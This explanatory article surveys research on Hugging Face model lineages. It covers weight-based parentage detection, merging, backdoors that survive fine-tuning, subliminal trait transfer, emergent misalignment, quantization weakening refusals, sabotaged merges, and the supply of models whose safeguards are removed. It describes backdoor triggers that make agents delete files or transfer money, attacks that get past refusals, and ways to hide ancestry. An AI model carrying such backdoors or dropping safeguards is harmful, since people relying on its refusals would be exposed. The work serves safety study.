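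A derivative's model card is also shorter than its parent's, on average by about half, or roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merges and quantized models, which suggests that fine-tuning software writes them.

It is hard to establish how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues requested the card for every model and got one for 67% of them. Horwitz and colleagues wrote in the same year that over 60% of models had none. The two groups may have treated very short or automatically generated cards differently, since the shortest card Laufer and colleagues retrieved was 11 characters long. The count by Laufer and colleagues seems safer because they describe how they made it. Both groups agree that cards often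 omit basic facts. Horwitz and colleagues found accuracy figures for fewer than 15% of models.

### Descriptions are not weights

All of this evidence concerns what people write about their models. If someone uploads an unaltered copy of Gemma and labels it MIT-licensed, its "genes" have mutated in Laufer and colleagues' sense, even though its weights are the same. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests doesn't change its "genes" if the tags stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that the weights, which they did not use, could contain further information.

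The sibling result is probably reversed when the weights themselves are compared. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that the changes made by separate rounds of fine-tuning are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose two people fine-tune the same model, and each moves its weights a distance d from the original. If the two changes are at right angles, the new models are 1.41d apart by Pythagoras' theorem, so each is closer to its parent than to its sibling. If the changes have a correlation of r, the siblings are d√(2(1 − r)) apart, so they are closer to each other than to their parent only when r is above 0.5. This can happen when the two models share training data or descend from the same intermediate fine-tuned model.

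The sibling finding is therefore good evidence about what people want from derivatives and how they label them, but weak evidence about whether the contents of one model's weights reach another's, which is the kind of heredity that matters for a germline.

A model's ancestry carries some information about its behaviour. Horwitz and colleagues studied the family of Mistral-7B, a French language model. Of its 17,500 members, only 300 had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The researchers predicted each model's score by averaging those of its five nearest relatives in the tree. The predictions were useful but far from exact, with a typical error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline that ignored the tree. The complex-systems newsletter writer manlius points out that models with a common ancestor can behave differently after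 training, and unrelated ones can acquire similar abilities.

### Finding a parent that nobody declared

Researchers can often identify a model's parent from its weights, even when the uploader doesn't name it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a derivative remains far closer to its parent than to any model trained separately. Horwitz and colleagues used distances between weights, upload times and typical patterns such as clusters of quantized copies to fill in missing links in their map.

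In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights in each layer's attention matrices were spread, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the resulting curves for the two models. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs of models, which are typically between 0.3 and 0.7.

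Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, so that anybody could run such a check. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix, using a fixed rule to sample the same positions in every model of the same shape. It then compares the sampled weights directly, and also compares the spread of the weights in each layer, the small sets of weights that scale each layer's signals, and a set of values that stay the same when someone rotates or reorders a matrix. A statistical model combines these results into a probability.

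Related models can score far higher than unrelated ones on the direct comparison. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

For a broader test, Bin Adil and Aamir took 13 models whose parentage the publishers had documented elsewhere and checked each against eight possible parents. The tool ranked the right parent first all 13 times. In 107 comparisons between unrelated models, the highest probability it gave was 66%, below the 90% required for a match.

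These results are excellent, but the test was very small. With no false positives in 107 attempts, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 3% by the usual 95% standard. Similarly, with 13 successes out of 13, the actual success rate could be as low as about 80%. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge this and say readers should take the score as an absence of errors at this scale.

They also tested cases they expected to be difficult. SOLAR-10.7B's makers built it by expanding an existing network from 32 layers to 48. The tool found no match, because it compares models layer by layer and stops when the numbers of layers differ. Ng's RYS-XLarge, with its seven duplicated layers, would presumably go undetected too, even though all its weights came from its parent. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could also reorder or rotate its matrices, which defeats all but one of the four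 comparisons.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Merged models are harder to trace, but simple arithmetic makes it possible. The toy network used earlier to explain merging had base weights (3, −1) and task vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1). Subtracting the base from the averaged model, (3.5, −1.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5). The only combination of the task vectors that gives this result is half of each.

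Bin Adil and Aamir do the same with about 500,000 sampled weights from each type of matrix. They look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model, requiring the proportions to add up to one. This requirement has the same effect as subtracting the base. Without it the calculation fails, because fine-tuned versions of one model are so nearly identical that many different mixtures fit almost equally well.

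For a merge called Monarch-7B, the maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the mixture varied from layer to layer. The proportions recovered for its attention matrices followed the maker's published curve with a correlation of 0.999.

Recognising that a model is a merge can be harder than recovering its proportions. The tool labels a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the difference left by the best single parent. For Monarch-7B the figure was only 22%, so the tool labelled it ambiguous even though it had estimated the proportions nearly correctly. A threshold low enough to include Monarch-7B would cause false alarms, because adding an irrelevant second parent to an ordinary fine-tuned model can remove about 25% by chance.

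The method also requires the user to list the possible parents. AlphaMonarch-7B descends directly from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch-7B was among the candidates, the method correctly gave it a share of 1.000. When the candidates included AlphaMonarch-7B's grandparents but not Monarch-7B, the method gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. That share reflects only older ancestry, though it could be mistaken for part of the model's recipe.

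### How the signal fades over generations

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test of whether one model was derived from another, using the models' behaviour as well as their weights. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and use the difference to build a third network, which represents what fine-tuning changed. For language models, they then give all three networks the same 300 prompts and convert the answers into vectors. If the child came from that parent, a combination of the child's vector and the third network's should closely match the parent's.

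On fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the test recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. An earlier method that compared only weights recognised 80% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 33% of false ones on the same Llama models. A 2% false-positive rate is low enough for a dispute between two companies but much less useful for mapping a whole hub, since checking one model against 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about 20 false parents.

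Shang and colleagues fine-tuned small image classifiers over several generations to see how long the signal lasts. The similarity score was typically 0.83 to 0.88 between a model and its parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. A great-grandparent can therefore still be distinguished from an unrelated model, but the gap is less than half as wide as it is for a parent. The exact scores varied with the type of model.

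Distillation is a more serious obstacle, because the student inherits no weights from its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir say their method cannot detect it. To get around this, Shang and colleagues took a network with the suspected ancestor's structure and the weights the ancestor had before training. They trained this network on the student's answers, then tested it in the student's place. When the original classifier was 90% accurate and the student 65%, they identified the relationship 76% of the time. When the student was only 49% accurate, they identified it 36% of the time. They call the 76% result almost perfect, but that overstates it, since the test missed about one case in four.

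Pruning, or deleting some of a model's weights, also hides its ancestry if enough are removed. In language models and image generators, removing half the weights made the test much less reliable but badly damaged the models, so pruning is a poor way to hide ancestry.

The experiments stop at four generations, while the longest lineages on Hugging Face run to nearly 40. An investigator can still trace a long lineage one step at a time if every model in it is public. If someone deleted a model or never uploaded it, the investigator has to compare the models on either side of the gap, and the signal between them is weaker.

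## What derivatives inherit, lose and recombine

A derivative usually starts out with most of its parent's behaviour, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, measured how well a model's relatives predict its test scores. They collected 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ranking that RYS-XLarge once led. Their simplest method predicts a model's score by averaging the scores of its closest relatives. For 200 models from many families, these predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.523, where 1 would be perfect. A more elaborate method, which also uses patterns in which models answer which questions correctly, reached 0.579. A method that used each model's size, architecture and type but not its relatives reached only 0.256.

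Models resemble their relatives more in some abilities than in others. Among descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, the simple average had a correlation of 0.433 for graduate-level science questions and 0.175 for following instructions. That test included only 18 models, so both figures are rough, and the gap was smaller among the 200 (0.480 against 0.373). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a lot and specialised knowledge much less. They did not test refusals, but refusing is also a way of responding to instructions, and developers usually train it in late, so it may be one of the less heritable traits.

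### Hidden triggers and inherited weaknesses

A parent model can also pass on a backdoor that its maker hid. A model with a backdoor misbehaves when it encounters a particular word or situation, called the trigger, and acts normally the rest of the time. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless the trigger happens to come up. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports an experiment on agents, models that use software tools on a person's behalf. The researchers planted backdoors in the models and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as a later developer unaware of the backdoor would. After thousands of clean examples, the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time in one test environment and every time in another.

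Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found that backdoors persisted less after a different kind of training. They gave Qwen3-8B a trigger, such as the name of a particular city, that made it delete a file or transfer money. They then trained in a second trigger. The first trigger stopped working in about 56% of 115 experiments. It survived intact in 15%, survived partially in 10% and set off the second trigger's action in 19%. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the second trigger, nearly all the surviving first triggers also stopped working, although traces of them remained in the model's internal calculations.

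The two results are compatible. Training on clean examples that never contain the trigger does little to change the model's response to it, whereas a second trigger probably relies on some of the same weights. Huang and colleagues found that when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the first never survived intact. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for some ordinary purpose is training on clean examples, and shouldn't expect this to remove the trigger's effect.

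Parents also pass on weaknesses that nobody planted. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics adapter into several released models and attacked the results with software that searches for wordings that get past a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 24% of plainly worded harmful requests and 48% under attack. Its merged versions complied with 10% to 24% of the plain requests and 28% to 38% under attack. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose only from 20% to 22% under attack, and its merged versions stayed at or below 12%. The two families look about equally safe on plain requests, but they differ under attack, and the merged versions inherited that difference from the released models.

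### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, this student named cats as its favourite animal far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

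A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on number tasks is a + b, its liking for cats is b, and both weights start at 0. Someone makes a cat-loving teacher by raising b to 1, which also raises the teacher's number output to 1. A student starts from (0, 0) and trains only on the teacher's numbers until its own a + b reaches 1. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each rises to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats. In a student from another family, the liking for cats might depend on a third weight that the number task doesn't use, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

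*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a general argument along these lines by Cloud and colleagues. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ, and the matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's initial outputs by about Jδ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative, so the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

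This argument depends on a shared starting point, so Tang and colleagues tested whether the effect does too. They mainly used very small Pythia research models, with 160 million weights each, and also tested models from the OLMo family. They counted the students that named their teacher's favourite animal with higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
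|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common ancestor is therefore not essential, but the effect is much weaker without one. Part of the signal is how often the teacher produces each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

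The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test conversation opened with the same standard instruction as the training data. Without that instruction, the rate was 12.9%. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues got the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a far smaller model, so Nief and colleagues' description of it as an artefact of adapters is too strong as a general claim.

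Most of this evidence concerns models' favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the result to models that handle images, notes that misaligned behaviour can pass the same way, most strongly between models with the same base. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, which makes testing difficult. When one member of a model family is distilled into another, removing objectionable text from the training data may not be enough to stop misaligned behaviour from passing between them.

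### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident

Safeguards can disappear without anyone trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and several later studies as showing that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safeguards. Screening the data for harmful examples does not help, because it contains none.

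One explanation is that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually goes on to refuse after an apology and to help after "Sure". Fine-tuning on examples that all start by helping makes openings like "Sure" more likely, even for requests unlike any in the data.

The damage isn't universal. Some of Ma and colleagues' merges added one whole mathematics adapter to one model, which is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. Before the change, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of 400 harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 17%. Neither complied more often at any adapter strength, and their rates fell to as low as 9% and 7%. The researchers traced most of that drop to how their scoring handled requests for copyrighted text, so the safest reading is no change. Mistral-7B had weaker refusals to begin with and complied with 48% of the requests, while its versions with an added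 skill complied with 51% to 65%. Models with strong refusals may therefore tolerate harmless fine-tuning better, although three models are too few to establish that.

It is hard to tell how often this happens on the hubs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) audits public fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, but its sample favours well-documented models and includes some whose makers removed refusals on purpose, so it does not give an overall rate. Makers who notice a loss can sometimes repair it. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safer one. In a version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics, this slightly improved mathematical performance and reduced harmful answers to below the original model's level.

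Narrow training can also cause broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selection of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the model had learned something about bad intent as well as bad code. The team found a weaker effect in open models. Someone who fine-tunes a model on low-quality code could in principle cause a mild case without knowing it, and coding tests would not reveal it.

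### What rounding does to refusals

Quantization changes every weight slightly and involves no new training data, but it can reduce a model's refusals without making its answers worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers scored 8 points higher than the original's on similarity to reference answers. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, which use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. In a popular group of formats with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model.

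Other researchers have found little change, or more refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on rounding weights after training inconclusive and notes that larger models seem to behave more consistently than smaller ones.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers a good explanation for the disagreement. Kaya rounded three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to 4 bits. Llama 3.2 3B then complied with 34.8% of a set of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often, but only when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B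 showed no significant change.

Kaya then altered the rounding errors while keeping their overall size the same. Shuffling them among the weights moved refusals up or down by a few points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing every error, so that each weight that had gone up went down and vice versa, reversed the effect on refusals. Halving the errors instead produced about half of Llama's change. The effect on refusals therefore depends on which weights the rounding raises and which it lowers, and this can differ in another 4-bit copy of the same model. A third 4-bit format affected neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

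Quantizing to 8 bits did not change the overall rate of harmful answers, but the verdict on whether an answer was harmful still changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts when Kaya supplied the start of the answer. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that a copy is less safe. A large change in the overall rate is much better evidence. Quantized copies are among the most common derivatives, so someone has to measure that change for each copy. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantizes it.

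### Retraining on a parent's output as random drift

These studies mostly compare one model with the next. Gilestro asks what happens over many generations, and treats a model's knowledge as a collection of items, such as facts, skills or habits. Each item has a frequency p, the chance that a single sample of the model's output contains it. To make a child, someone draws n samples from the parent and trains the child to reproduce the frequencies in those samples. By chance, some items are more common in the samples than in the parent, some are rarer, and some are missing. When the same process happens in genes, biologists call it random drift.

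Gilestro measures diversity as H, the chance that two random samples show different items:

H = 1 − (the sum of p² over all items)

To see how H changes, pick two samples at random from the n that trained the child, allowing the same one to come up twice. That happens with probability 1/n, and the two then match. Otherwise they are independent draws from the parent, and they differ with probability H. The child's diversity is therefore (1 − 1/n) times the parent's on average, and after t generations it is

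H0(1 − 1/n)^t

where H0 is the diversity at the start. With 200 samples a generation, diversity falls by 0.5% each time and takes 138 generations to halve. Rare items go much sooner. One that appears in 1 output in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from the first sample of 200. Once it is gone, later generations cannot learn it from their parents.

The formula follows exactly from the assumptions, and Gilestro's simulations matched it to within 0.5%. Trained networks match it only roughly. A small image generator retrained on its own images of handwritten digits went from 30 kinds of digit to one in 15 generations, faster than the formula predicts. Networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly, because they assign some probability to items that were not in their training data.

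The formula assumes that everything in the child model comes from the sample, so it fits best when someone repeatedly trains a new model from scratch on another model's output. In most lineages on Hugging Face, derivatives start from their parent's weights and keep much of what the sample leaves out.

### Why the number of real samples matters

Adding some real data in each generation slows the loss, much as immigrants bring new genes into a small population. Suppose each training set contains m real samples alongside the n from the parent, and m is much smaller than n. Drift removes about H/n of diversity per generation. Meanwhile, about 2m/n of all possible pairs now include a real sample. These pairs differ with probability H*, the diversity of the real data, instead of H, so they add about (2m/n)(H* − H). Diversity settles where the loss equals the gain:

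H/n = (2m/n)(H* − H), which gives H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1)

The diversity preserved does not depend on the size of the training set, n. A larger set dilutes the real samples but also drifts more slowly, and the two effects cancel. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity of the real data, and ten preserve 95%. This holds whether those ten are 5% of a set of about 200 or 0.0005% of a set of two million, though the larger set would take far longer to settle at that level.

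High overall diversity does not protect any particular item. A batch of m real samples contains an item of frequency p with probability of about 1 − e^(−mp), so an item that appears once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of being in a batch of 10,000. Choosing the samples deliberately helps. When Gilestro simulated 1,000 items in ten topics, devoting all the real samples to one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them across all ten saved 7%.

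Gilestro derived the rule about the count and confirmed it in simulation. In the trained networks, real data reduced the loss in every case, but the image generator needed about twice the share of real data that the simulation did. Gilestro did not test the rule in language models. The nearest evidence comes from other researchers, who found that models with 600 million to 13 billion weights can learn a rare behaviour from about 250 documents, even though the larger models train on about 20 times as much text. Gilestro regards this as the same rule, but the finding concerns how a model acquires a behaviour during its original training, which is not quite the same as how a lineage keeps one.

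If the rule holds for language models, a line of distilled models could easily lose its refusals of unusual but dangerous requests, unless someone included examples of those refusals in every generation's training data.

### Merging as recombination

In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot come together in one descendant. Sexual reproduction can combine them, and Gilestro argues that merging does the same for models. To test this, Gilestro trained three adapters for a Qwen2.5 model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and merged them. When the base model had half a billion weights, the merged model answered 65% of all questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best of the three parents. With 7 billion weights, the merged model scored 87% and the best parent 81%. Only the merged models were competent at all three tasks.

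The advantage disappeared on deliberately harder tasks. The merged 7-billion-weight model scored 41%, the same as its best parent. A system that kept the three specialists separate and sent each question to the right one scored 50%. Averaging three models leaves each one's special training at a third of its strength, and a difficult skill may not survive that. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar problem for Darwin in 1867. If children were averages of their parents, a rare advantage would halve with each generation until it was negligible. Averaged weights have this problem, but genes don't, because a child inherits each one whole or not at all.

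Repeated merging can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Gilestro trained three lines of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for six generations, teaching each line one new skill per generation from a public dataset. Lines that never merged finished at 80% accuracy. Lines that had to merge with another line every generation kept up at first, but their accuracy then fell from 65% to 27%. Lines allowed to skip merges that lowered their score finished at 79%. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back did less harm than merging with a contemporary, and left accuracy at 66%.

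Lineages can also become unable to merge, just as separate species cannot produce fertile offspring. Experiments suggest that this happens when models have learned conflicting responses to the same inputs, rather than when their weights have drifted too far apart. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers to give different names to some of the same images. As the share of conflicting names rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%, and matching up the two networks' neurons before averaging did not restore it. Other pairs learned different sets of images, so their training did not conflict. Even after more than six times the original training, each of these models scored about 50% alone, while their merge scored 95.5%.

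Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for sorting a list when the request does not give a direction. When the conventions conflicted completely, the merged model scored between 2% and 16% in three runs, while the parents scored 23% to 25% each. Specialists trained on unrelated tasks merged better after longer training. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the parents disagreed more often on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.45. The distance between their weights did not predict the damage. In biology, incompatibility can also arise from changes that are each harmless in their own lineage. Gilestro reproduced this in simulation but did not see it in a trained network.

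### Can safe models make an unsafe merge?

Merging two safety-trained models can preserve one skill and destroy the other, perhaps because the models' habits conflict. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 1B to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two in four ways. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of disguised harmful requests, close to the refusing parent's 88%. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 13%, which is worse than guessing among the four grades.

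The researchers attribute the collapse in grading to the size of the changes, because the refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading training. That is probably part of the cause, but grading still collapsed under three of the four methods when they cut the refusal data to the same size as the grading data. The two parents had also learned incompatible responses to a harmful request, a grade and a refusal, and a merged model can give only one at a time.

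Merging a model with a less safe one usually makes it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma and Qwen models with their own versions from before instruction training. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the earlier versions, while scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed. When Ma and colleagues merged models with a version whose safeguards had been removed, compliance with harmful requests rose steadily as that version's share of the merge increased, reaching 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama.

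*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), ordinary merged models mostly gave harmful answers about as often as their parent models. Two Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 3.1% and 8.1% of requests, and the model merged from them did so for 1.9%. For two Llama 3 models, the rates were 1.0% and 1.9% before merging and 3.1% after. The researchers then altered pairs of models so that changes with a limited effect in each parent would combine into a harmful change. The models merged from these pairs gave harmful answers to between 72% and 85% of requests.

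Merging apparently safe models can therefore produce an unsafe one, but the clear cases involve sabotage. Li and colleagues describe the parent models as about as safe as the unmodified ones, which is true for Mistral. But one prepared Llama 2 parent gave harmful answers 26% of the time, against 3% for the original, and a Llama 3 parent did so 23% of the time, against 1%. Anyone who compared those two parents with the originals before merging would have had a warning.

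## Versions with safeguards removed: who makes them, how they spread and what they are used for

Researchers prepared those sabotaged merges for an experiment, but many people on the public hubs remove safeguards and advertise the removal in the model's name. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. The resulting safety-removed version answers requests that the original would refuse and otherwise works much as before. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such changes.

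### Three attempts to count them

The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything uploaded by 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

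The remaining 12,360 repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026. They consist of 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. An original is a model whose safety behaviour somebody changed on purpose. A compressed copy is an existing safety-removed model that somebody repackaged, usually by quantizing it.

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgments, so it is unclear how many of the 12,360 are mistakes or how many real cases GPT-5 rejected. The search also missed anyone who removed a model's safeguards without mentioning it, and it looked for models on only one hub. The totals give a rough picture of the supply, but they could easily be off by 10% or 20%.

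*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) also searched Hugging Face by keyword and had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models made for fiction that still refuse harmful requests.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead linked 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets, then trained a classifier to infer whether each model lacked safeguards from the models and datasets linked to it. Even a model with an uninformative description probably lacks safeguards if its parent is a safety-removed version and its training data are toxic. The classifier flagged 11,598 models as lacking safeguards in data from July 2025. The researchers sent harmful requests to a sample of 84 and confirmed that none had effective safeguards.

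| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| Main method | Keywords and machine classification | Keywords | Links to parents and datasets |
| Models found | 12,182 | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Share that are compressed | 67% | 47.5% | 74.5% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Not tested | 80%, against 19% for unmodified models | 69%, against 23% for models with safeguards |

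The totals count different things, although they look similar. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards to remove. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, four times the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj recorded. Much of the difference comes from seven general-purpose models by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, which had no safeguards removed and account for about 73 million downloads.

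Sokhansanj's total is therefore the better guide to how widely versions with safeguards removed circulate. It is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular Qwen model, and the repositories it covers made up about 0.4% of all models on Hugging Face at the time. But the number of downloads doesn't show how many people use these versions, because someone who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it again each time, while one download can serve everyone who uses a website.

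### How readily they comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, from a preprint of the same study.) For plainly harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Modification did little obvious damage to the models' output, since only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense.

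Model size had no consistent effect on compliance, and one model with about 14 billion weights complied more often than many larger ones. Among the five unmodified models, one that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model complied with 39% of the requests, and none of the other four complied with more than 18%.

Most people would consider some of the requests harmless. Sokhansanj based part of the test on Chinese and European regulations, so it includes a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty as well as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The 80% figure therefore measures how often a model complies, and overstates how often it produces something dangerous. The test also did not pair each modified model with its own original. But a 60-point gap is far too large for these problems to explain.

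When someone compresses a model whose safeguards have been removed, the copy inherits the change. Lin and colleagues tested a small sample of compressed models and found that they complied with 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from. The person who makes the copy does not need to remove any safeguards or know how to, because one person's change passes to all copies made from the altered model.

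### Many makers, few large copiers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had made an original safety-removed model. Of these accounts, 61% had published only one. The 22 most active accounts produced 31% of the originals.

Nearly as many accounts (1,011) had published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of all the copies, and the largest made 36%. Only 24% of makers also published copies. 10a Labs saw no sign that makers and copiers coordinate. The copiers take what is public, and the largest runs a partly automated service that takes requests from anyone. Another of the top three had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the 364 with safeguards removed seem to have been incidental.

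Making originals has become much easier. Until November 2025, a maker needed to understand the internal workings of language models or prepare special training data. A program released that month automates the job. In the 22 months before its release, makers published about 89 originals a month. In the four and a half months after, they published about 338 a month, so more than 40% of all the originals appeared in that final period. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055.

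The program probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced slightly more than half of the new originals, and people apparently made the other 155 or so a month in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the program, because many makers don't say which method they used. The earlier average also covers nearly two years, so it doesn't show any growth during that time.

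Makers modify whichever models are popular. Models descended from Meta's Llama and from Alibaba's Qwen each make up about 30% of the repositories in the study. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new safety-removed repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Qwen. Several of the most prolific makers still work mostly on Western models, which supports that explanation. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a gaming computer or a good laptop.

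### How much the copies matter

Counting compressed copies may overstate their importance. Sokhansanj found that models labelled as quantized (compressed) made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that people mostly download full-precision versions.

The 10.1% share for compressed copies is probably too low. The most downloaded account in Sokhansanj's data had 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs lists the same account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Unless most of its downloads were of something else, compressed copies must have had at least a fifth of the total. Sokhansanj inferred precision from labels, set aside a third of the repositories because their labels were unclear, and counted models with no label as full precision. The figures also leave out downloads from other sites.

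Downloads are even more concentrated than copying. Five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, and 20 accounts had 85.8%. (The study's abstract says the top 5% of accounts had over 60%. That must be a slip, because 5% would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone had far more than that.)

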